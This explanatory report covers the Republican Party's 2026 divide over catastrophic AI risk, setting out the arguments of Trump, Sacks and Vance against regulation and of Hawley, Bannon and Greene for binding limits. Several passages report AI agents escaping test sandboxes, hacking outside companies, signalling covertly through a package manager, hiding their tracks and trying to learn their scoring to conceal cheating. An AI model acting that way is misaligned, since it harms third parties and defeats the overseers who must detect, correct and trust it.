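# The Republican Party's division over catastrophic AI risk

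## Who disagrees in the Republican Party, and about what

Republicans disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and about whether the government should act on that danger. President Donald Trump dismisses the warnings and opposes any slowdown. David Sacks, who ran White House AI policy until March 2026, shares that view. Vice President JD Vance has mostly shared it too, though he added more qualifications over the year. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene want stronger checks on the companies that build AI, and in polls most Republican voters lean toward that position. The dispute became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. By early December Republicans had lost both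 chambers of Congress, and people who hope to lead the party after Trump were discussing AI in their speeches.

Republicans combine their answers to the two questions in different ways. Some may take the danger seriously but oppose a slowdown because they think China would not slow down too. Others may consider human extinction far-fetched and still want federal experts to test models before release. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, takes a position somewhat different from both Trump's and Hawley's. He told the Associated Press (AP) in September that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the country in the AI race.

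### Loss of control, catastrophe and the other worries

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A chatbot that insults a customer against its maker's intentions does not qualify, because the maker can switch it off. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future. Loss of control could cause such a catastrophe, but so could misuse of a model that follows instructions, for instance if a terrorist group used it to design a biological weapon.

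Lawmakers define the risks more loosely. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025, lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They range from subverting a shutdown mechanism to deviating from rules the system's designers set. The bill does not require that people be unable to stop the system, so on a literal reading a chatbot that is rude against its designers' rules qualifies. Loss of control is one kind of "adverse AI incident" under the bill, along with weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure and the erosion of civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". *The Frontier Act* (2026), another bill in Congress, uses "catastrophic risk" as a legal term and weighs it against the benefits of a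 frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

Job losses, harm to children, censorship and data centres are separate issues from catastrophic risk, but the same politicians often raise them alongside it. Hawley told AP that the country needs to protect workers, children online and people living near data centres, and added that frontier models must not "blow up the internet and/or the world." In an opinion article, *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee (2026) opens with a researcher's warning that AI could escape human control, then turns to child sexual abuse material, copyright, faked voices of Tennessee musicians and rising utility rates.

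Software can replace a company's clerks, and a data centre can push up a town's electricity bills, even when the AI works as intended. These problems are different from losing control of AI, and they need different remedies. Blackburn's proposal to make data-centre operators pay for their own power and water, for example, would do nothing about a model that resists shutdown. Republicans who are alarmed about one of these problems may not be alarmed about the others. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December, Vance said that robots "could turn us into wage slaves in our own country", as Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026) reported. That warning is about who gets the money, and it would make sense even if AI always followed instructions.

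### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

In debates about AI, "superintelligence" usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most domains. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as a theoretical stage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "artificial superintelligence" partly by its danger. A system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, can match or exceed people across most tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could get round human control.

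On 29 September 2026 Trump gave nearly the same words a different meaning in an executive order. The order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. It leaves earlier regulations and contracts alone. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the full text. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. An email spam filter fits that definition, so it counts as "Super Intelligence" for official purposes.

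The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting the technology's growing abilities. The old definition applies until a law or another presidential order changes it. The order presents the new name as a better description of what the technology can do, and Trump told reporters that the old one was "like fake news". Hindustan Times interprets the change as an attempt to repair a bad brand at a time of public anger over electricity prices and jobs. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House the same day as the order.

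The renaming makes the argument harder to follow. At Samford, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, Vance said, "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine," provided that man stays in control of the robots. The magazine took him to be using the White House's term for AI in general, but a listener who knew only the older meaning would have heard the vice president vouch for machines far smarter than people. A proposal to ban superintelligence can also now sound like a proposal to ban every AI product on the market.

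### The main people

- Donald Trump is president. He has signed every federal order on AI since January 2025, and Cyprus Mail calls him the party's "undisputed king-maker".
- JD Vance is vice president and a likely presidential candidate in 2028. Cyprus Mail describes him as a frontrunner in the polls, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio now about as popular.
- David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House "AI and crypto czar" until 26 March 2026. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports that he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work a year, and that he moved to co-chair the president's technology council. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) had announced the council's first members the day before.
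- Josh Hawley is a senator from Missouri. Besides sponsoring the bill with Blumenthal, he opened an investigation into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in September 2026.
- Steve Bannon holds no office. He was a senior adviser to Trump and now hosts the political programme *War Room*.
- Marjorie Taylor Greene represented a Georgia district in the House until 5 January 2026, when her resignation took effect. Radar Online's *'MAGA Is Dead'* (2026) quotes her pronouncing Trump's movement dead in September, while she declined to join the Democrats. She now criticises the party largely from outside it.
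- Susie Wiles was White House chief of staff until 6 November 2026. She has moved to Trump's political operation, according to CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026).
- Stephen Miller, the architect of Trump's immigration policy, took over from Wiles on 9 November. CBS News does not connect the change with AI. Mint's *Who is Stephen Miller?* (2026) suggests that his command of executive power could bring a burst of presidential orders, which matters here because orders have been Trump's main instrument of AI policy.

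### The summer break-ins and the September appeals

According to Blackburn, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 escaped from a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the outside world, and attacked another AI company, while sending each other tens of thousands of messages and trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed the same month that three of its models had reached the open internet during tests and hacked three organisations.

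This account comes from an opinion article by Senator Blackburn, and her remark that not a single human was involved leaves out the people who set up the tests. AP confirms her central claim that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own. The break-ins meet only half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their makers' intentions, but neither Blackburn nor AP describes people trying and failing to stop them. They would clearly count under the looser wording of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

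Warnings from inside the industry followed. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". Truthout's *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* reports that a former Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI made appeals that AP describes as calls for more government oversight. Truthout, which adds Google DeepMind to the list, describes them as suggestions of a slowdown that the companies would probably police themselves. This difference matters because a Republican could welcome government testing and still oppose any slowdown.

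Trump replied on the Monday by denouncing a "conspiracy", and several Republicans in Congress suspected a commercial motive. In *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Raw Story, an outlet hostile to the party, portrays lawmakers who trust the technology but distrust the largest companies that make it. Because Hawley distrusts the companies, he wants the government to inspect their models, but an equally distrustful colleague may conclude that the talk of doom is a sales pitch. Both now had something concrete to argue over, whereas before July a sceptic could fairly say that nobody had seen an AI system break into a company without being told to.

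### Chronology

- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that makes "global AI dominance" national policy.
- February 2025: Vance tells a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could curb AI innovation.
- 29 September 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their bill for mandatory federal testing of advanced AI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register.
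- 26 March 2026: Sacks leaves the post of AI czar.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, which encourages developers to give the government early access to models; Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that drafts had set 90 days and the final order 30.
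- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into another AI company, and Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, Altman and Musk call for greater oversight.
- 14 September 2026: Trump writes that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
- 29 September 2026: Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence", and technology executives sign the White House accord.
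- 3–9 November 2026: Republicans lose both chambers of Congress, and Miller replaces Wiles.
- 1 December 2026: Vance warns at Samford of "wage slaves" and says that man must control the robots.

### Why "elite against base" is only roughly right

The party is divided partly between leaders who favour AI and voters who fear it. The president and vice president favour it, House Speaker Mike Johnson has largely deferred to the White House, in AP's account, and most Republican voters are on the other side. But some of the party's elite are also wary of AI, including Senators Hawley and Blackburn, and Bannon, who has worked in the White House. *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Bannon and Blackburn were both on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, alongside the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the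 leaders of two large union organisations. Blackburn does not fit neatly into either camp, because she welcomes legislation against catastrophic risk but has also drafted a TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would give the president the single national rulebook he has asked for.

Donors also fund both sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending on the 2026 elections by AI-focused super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Of this, $27.9 million came from the tech right, meaning the investors, executives and allied officials in the Republican coalition who favour light regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave its main network $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave another $25 million with Anna Brockman. The remaining $44.4 million came from groups that want stricter rules, though some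 of these groups work mainly for Democrats. One of their networks has a Republican arm, Defending Our Values, and Anthropic gave $40 million to that network's nonprofit.

The populist right, meaning Republicans and media figures who distrust large technology companies and would use government against them, had no such committees of its own, according to Gage, but both the industry's committees and the safety groups' were interested in its candidates. So an AI company's money might have helped a Republican who ran on standing up to AI companies. Technology executives are also divided. Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, was among those asking for more oversight in September.

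Who speaks for Republican voters is disputed. Humans First, a group that campaigns against data centres and is chaired by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, says it represents Trump's base. Its spokesman Chris Barron told Axios that Trump would come to "understand what the base of his party wants." But Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* also reports that conservative outlets have disowned the group, that critics call it a front for the left, and that people familiar with the administration say it has no influence there.

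Voters who want the same policy may also want it for unrelated reasons. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The poll covered the whole public, including Democrats, and a sizeable minority took the other side. Respondents could want guardrails because they worry about electricity bills, a child's chatbot or human extinction, and the 71% figure doesn't separate these reasons.

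## The case made by Trump, Sacks and Vance against acting on loss-of-control warnings

Trump, Sacks and Vance reject the stricter guardrails that most of the public wants. They have made their case a piece at a time since early 2025, in posts, podcasts and interviews. Put together, it rests on five premises:

1. The warnings are speculative. Earlier predictions of runaway AI failed, and nobody has shown that AI is about to escape human control.
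2. The companies that issue the warnings would gain from the rules they ask for, because those rules would burden smaller rivals more.
3. Existing law is largely sufficient. Companies already answer in court for negligence, defective products and deceiving their customers.
4. Central control of AI endangers liberty more than AI does, because a government that approves models can also censor them.
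5. Delay costs growth and security, since China would keep going.

The three men conclude that Washington should not slow AI development or require companies to get its approval before releasing a model. Sacks has argued for all five claims, while Trump relies mostly on those about speculation and growth, and Vance on those about the companies' motives and China.

### Sacks: failed predictions, then product liability

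In May 2025, on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts, Sacks counted AI growing beyond human control among the "legitimate things to worry about". But he complained that companies had an agenda and had hyped the worry far past the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, quotes these remarks.

Sacks gave his reasons in a post on X that August, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints. "Doomers", his word for people who expect an AI catastrophe, had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and reach superintelligence alone. Sacks argued that the opposite was happening, because the leading models scored about the same on standard tests and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought could not happen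 during a take-off. He added that models were specialising, some in coding and some in mathematics, and that they could not set their own goals, so people had to prompt them and check the results. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, a situation he called "Goldilocks", though Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that "this could change".

This was decent evidence against the prediction he had picked, because similar test scores suggest that no laboratory was far ahead of the rest by 2025. But similar scores are no reason to think the models are safe, and the break-ins of July 2026 involved models from two companies.

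The market also changed, by Sacks's own account. On 13 September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman that their two companies held a "duopoly on frontier intelligence", and noted their claim that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, was widening their lead. This description is much closer to the take-off he had dismissed than to the five-way contest he had welcomed. He said he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. He took the duopoly as a reason for Washington to stay out, because two companies that set the pace can slow down whenever they like.

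Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. "So just do it," Sacks wrote, and he told the two men to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He also disputed the independence of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He argued that companies already had good reason to be careful, because a truly damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits and customers avoid unpredictable products. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, he considered it "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability.

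Sacks repeated the point that week in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He called the public mood a panic, said the risks "can be managed", and advised Amodei, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook* reports that he told a Politico event on 16 September that developers would be liable if problems arose and that the country needed no new regulation.

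Sacks had already accused Anthropic of self-interest in October 2025, when he said it was pursuing "regulatory capture", which means using regulation to serve an industry's own ends, in this case through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In November he claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires from the effective altruism movement, had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). By January he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

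In August 2026 he turned on a plan for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea. Sacks said that the new body would really answer to the government and would test and approve models before release, so he named it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. (He had also had a part in stopping a draft executive order on AI that May.)

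Sacks also argued from liberty in the 2025 post, writing that the most likely AI dystopia was a "marriage of corporate and state power" that used safety as a pretext for censorship. After the midterms he went further, saying that Democrats would create a federal department of AI, which would hold up models until companies had dealt with its complaints about disinformation. He said this would end in a "surveillance and censorship state", a phrase that Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes from his podcast of 7 November.

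One of Sacks's remarks doesn't fit the rest. In a clip that circulated on 1 December, he said his "biggest worry" was a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He had Anthropic in mind and compared the result to Frankenstein's monster. This is very nearly what Amodei warns about, but he and Sacks disagree about whether Anthropic is causing the problem or preventing it.

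### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Sacks judges the warnings partly by who profits from them, so critics have asked whether he profits from his own position. He is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, and CBS News lists Airbnb, SpaceX and Facebook among the companies he has backed. SpaceX now has its own AI laboratory.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies, many with ties to AI, while shaping policy that could raise their value. Sacks called the story a "nothing burger" and said his side had already rebutted its accusations in detail. He also held White House ethics waivers, granted on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of his AI and cryptocurrency assets and that the rest were too small to influence him.

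A waiver allows an official to work legally on a subject, but it does not show that his advice is disinterested. By the standard Sacks applies to Amodei, Sacks's own holdings would be a reason to discount his advice, though they would not make him wrong about liability law.

### Trump: the hoax and the guardrail

Trump goes further than Sacks. In Ireland on 13 September, he blamed the new warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). The next day, on Truth Social, he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster".

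In his posts, Trump argues mainly that the people warning about AI have a poor track record. He wrote that those who fear AI and data centres are the same people who said that climate change would extinguish the world. Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* quotes that post and others, in which he said that such people do not have the country's interests at heart, wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and said that AI would be a bigger engine of development than oil or gold.

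The comparison with climate change fails even if one ignores the evidence for climate change, which Trump has long dismissed, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes. Many of September's warnings came from people who build AI for a living. Basu remarks that it was unclear whom Trump meant by "negative forces".

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder reading, saying the hoax was the claim that everybody would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. His version is much easier to defend, but hardly anybody had made the claim he was rejecting. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, citing The Guardian, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the work of making AI follow human intentions), put the chance of everybody dying within ten years at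 above 10 percent. Someone who thinks the true figure is 1 percent would agree with Johnson that we will probably all be alive, but might still want the government to act.

Trump's best-known line was that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He still accepted government intervention in AI companies. In the same post, which Sunil quotes in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026), he boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad things. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks defended the administration the next day.

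Trump objects to standing rules and prefers presidential discretion. Discretion has advantages in a fast-moving field, since a president can act in an afternoon and Congress may take years. But companies cannot know in advance what will get them into trouble, and how well the public is protected depends on who is president after Trump's term ends in January 2029, as it does now.

Trump also undercut Sacks by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. If strong rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies are not asking for them out of greed. The magazine also reports that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

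### Vance: a little more conceded each time

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. On the same trip, Sunil recalls, he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which could be dangerous or serve liberty depending on who held it. With that comparison he conceded the danger of misuse but not of loss of control, because a sword cannot act on its own.

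Three months later the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI takes over AI research, America and China race each other, and in one of two endings the machines kill nearly everyone. Vance said he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He then asked whether China would pause too, or whether Americans would end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (quoted in The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*).

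This was a bigger concession than the one in Paris. Vance treated loss of control as a question worth answering, and his objection to a pause was about China, so it would be much weaker if China agreed to stop too. He was more worried about AI companions for lonely people, which he said could be "profoundly dark and negative", but he doubted that three million truck drivers would lose their jobs.

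In mid-September 2026 he told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many frontier companies begging for regulation, and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He said Americans should not be scared of anything. But he acknowledged that the technology carried risks, and said the administration was concerned and wanted to regulate it intelligently.

Within days he was on stage with the All-In hosts in Los Angeles, where he complained that AI developers had announced "we've built Frankenstein" and then proposed a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to the transcript in The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*. If they would not stop, he said, they should give other companies the tools to defend themselves against AI hacking, which he accused them of withholding.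 He conceded that everyone he knew had told him Amodei was "very earnest" and was not seeking regulatory capture.

According to Digi24, the Guardian described Vance's willingness to consider the danger real as a break with Trump. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, sees his half-sceptical stance as a performance aimed at the next presidential campaign. It may well be, though politicians sometimes sincerely believe what is convenient for them.

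In an interview with NBC that Russian outlets reported on 2 October, Vance said that the risks of AI were real but that governments do not always respond in proportion, according to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026). He said that the main responsibility lay with developers, and feared that the proposed rules would in effect relieve them of it. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) confirms that he compared attempts to regulate AI with the response to COVID-19. By then he and Trump disagreed about whether there was a danger at all, but still agreed that the government should not slow the companies down.

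### Are the warnings still speculative after July?

The break-ins of July 2026 are the obvious test of this case. At a congressional panel in October, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that OpenAI's agents had coordinated by turning a package manager, a tool for installing software, into a message board (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). On Mehta's account, they targeted Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was scoring their work, because they feared the company would detect their cheating.

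OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, counts at least four breaches in all. He calls the known damage fairly benign because the agents had taken answers to a benchmark test.

Capable AI has now acted against its makers' intentions in the outside world, so loss-of-control warnings are no longer speculative in that respect. Sacks's 2025 remark that models cannot set their own objectives also looks dated, because these agents attacked another company while working on a task, though nobody told them to. The warnings are still speculative in that nobody has shown how AI would kill or permanently overpower humanity. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take control of the whole internet within six to twelve months met with plenty of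 doubt, according to Digi24. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, admitted that he found it hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone.

Defenders can fairly say that a week of confusion over some test answers is far less serious than extinction, and that the companies found the fault and tightened their safeguards. The delay should still worry them, because people can stop a runaway system only if they know that it is running and that it is theirs, and OpenAI did not know this for most of a week.

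### What a motive can prove

A company can profit from a true warning, so the way to test the warning is to check the evidence. The company's motives matter when its word is the only evidence. They matter less now that Hugging Face, a victim with no stake in OpenAI's lobbying, can give its own account of the attack.

The charge is a stronger argument against the proposed rules than against the warning itself. Testing and approval cost roughly the same for any company, so they burden small companies most, whatever Amodei's motives. Anthropic replies that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers, which answers much of the complaint if the exemptions are generous and last. Sacks can still object to particular requests, such as an antitrust exemption that would let the leading companies agree on a pace among themselves. Hawley, who takes the danger far more seriously, also opposes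 that exemption.

### Whether the courts are enough

Like Sacks, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, says that existing law covers AI companies, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. To win an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff must generally show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. OpenAI would be an inviting defendant because it was running the system itself and, the Times reported, had ignored employees' concerns about its security during testing.

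Other cases would be harder. Courts ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, notes that this is hard to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time. He warns of "victims without perpetrators". If outsiders have modified an openly available model, a court must also decide who is to blame. Software makers have also long been difficult to sue. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that they disclaim responsibility in the contracts users accept, and that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming.

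Strict liability would close some of these gaps. Under it a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as people who blast with dynamite do. DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial, compares AI to a pet tiger, whose owner is liable if it bites a neighbour, however well it was trained. American courts do not yet treat AI this way. The European Union has made the change through legislation, and its strict rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Relying on liability in the United States presumes that legislators will pass new laws or judges will work out how to apply the old ones. The investor Mark Cuban made much the same objection to Sacks directly, in a reply that Marcus quotes in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the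 industry, wants both liability and regulation and sees no reason to choose between them.

Sacks and Vance could object that government approval can protect companies from lawsuits, a concern that deserves more attention than it gets. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked most lawsuits against its maker under state law. An AI company with a federal certificate might try the same defence. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the statute that preserves the right to sue, so the concern is more an argument for careful drafting than one against testing.

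The bigger difficulty is that courts award damages after the harm. Damages can compensate a hacked company, but after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a suit, and after permanent disempowerment a court could no longer enforce its judgment.

Defenders reply that a company that fears a lawsuit over a cyberattack will improve its controls now, and that those same controls make the worst outcomes less likely. This argument has some merit and is probably the best one Sacks has. But a company can only lose what it owns, so once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, making the disaster ten times larger doesn't increase what it stands to lose. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. This would make more money available to victims, and insurers might demand precautions, but insurance couldn't compensate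 anyone if the world ended.

Courts can also act before harm occurs. In late September Florida's Republican attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved. Sacks opposes an approval regime and prefers to rely on existing law, but if the attorney general wins, existing law will have produced something very like that regime.

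### Liberty, and who already holds the power

The department of AI that Sacks warns about is a real proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Officials with that much power might well start asking companies for favours about content, and Sacks can point to the government's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic. But testing whether a model can hack a power station need not lead to censorship. A statute could limit the tests to a short list of dangerous abilities and let companies appeal to a judge. The bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation this autumn would have included such an appeal.

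The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic complicates his argument. Officials needed no new law to issue it, and Anthropic says they gave the company no specifics. Someone who fears government control of AI ought to want limits on the government's power, and legislation is the usual way to set them.

The people who issue the warnings also recognise the danger of concentrated power. Altman's September statement named two threats, losing control of the future to AI and one person or company using AI to impose a worldview on everybody else. Deciding which is worse requires judging how likely each is and whether people could recover from it. People have overthrown censors before, but by definition they could not undo a permanent loss of control. The comparison therefore favours Sacks only if he is right that loss of control is a remote threat.

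### The price of delay

Sacks says that federal regulators of aircraft and medicines take years to approve new products, and useful AI tools would presumably face similar delays. Whether those delays would be justified depends on how large the danger is. Sacks told CBS News that the risks can be managed, but he gave no estimate of them and did not say how he would know if he were wrong.

The other half of the premise is about China, and here two of Sacks's arguments conflict. He told CBS News that if America paused all development, the Chinese would "race ahead". That same week he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. He might answer that he meant a modest trade of power for reliability, which customers would reward, rather than a full stop, but Amodei was not asking for a full stop either. If the two companies are the frontier, as Sacks says, China gains as much ground from a slowdown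 they choose as from an equal one that Congress orders.

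## The case made by Hawley, Bannon and Greene for binding limits on AI

Like Sacks, Hawley and Bannon distrust the leading AI companies, but they conclude that Washington cannot let these companies decide when to slow down. Greene's best-known objection is about who writes the rules. All three draw on long-standing conservative ideas about corporate power, local self-government, work and man's place under God. Hawley and Bannon add a newer claim, the only one about catastrophic risk, that no company should be allowed to risk everyone's survival.

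### Corporate power and the dignity of work

Hawley gave the fullest version of the populist case on 4 September 2025, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right in Washington. He began with the epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a serpent and remains mortal. Hawley said the leaders of Silicon Valley were also trying to escape mortality. He called their creed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to remake or surpass human nature, and traced it to the eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that man would "transcend himself".

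Hawley starts from the claim that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. He says transhumanists regard the body's limits as defects and so have no place for farmers or construction workers, who live by physical labour. He argues that only a few people would enjoy the improved existence, and that they would rule the rest. He adds that smartphones, social media and the tech industry's other products have all moved power from users to companies, and that AI will move more. He concludes that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Senator Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025).

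Hawley argued that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". His case therefore depends on what AI does to workers and citizens. It doesn't require the engineers who build AI to be transhumanists, and many of them presumably have no wish to live forever.

Hawley said that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, which Vance had doubted. Hawley also cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. But he would object even if the government replaced every lost wage. In Hawley's view, a man without work cannot support a family or be independent, and so is not free. Hawley (2026) rejected a universal basic income on these grounds in *Hawley Op-Ed*, an article for The Free Press: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem."

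In his 2025 speech, Hawley called for the law to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, signing contracts and advising on critical medical treatment. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. People could sue over the use of their data, and Congress would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also wanted strict standards for chatbots that talk to minors, and freedom for the states to act before Washington did. In one sentence, he asked the government to inspect all frontier systems so that the public could understand what the companies planned, but he did not argue that AI might escape control.

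By June 2026 Hawley was presenting AI as a question about what kind of party the Republicans should be. At a gala of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours pro-worker policies, he said that AI left to itself "will choose the appetite" and concentrate power in very few hands. He said Republicans could be the "party of the boardroom", which serves donors and share prices, or the "party of the covenant", which serves workers, families and the poor (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026).

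In April, Hawley told a Southern Baptist seminary that the country's true foundation was the covenant of the Puritans who founded the Massachusetts Bay Colony in 1630, which is older than the Constitution, Baptist News Global reports. In June he made his case to the Teamsters union, where he attacked AI giants, including Amazon, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

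Growth figures are a poor reply to this argument. If the nation owes its workers a useful place in it, leaving them idle violates that obligation even if the country gets richer. But the covenant doesn't imply any particular policy on dangerous frontier models, so a Republican could agree with the whole speech and still vote against testing.

### Christian objections to surpassing man

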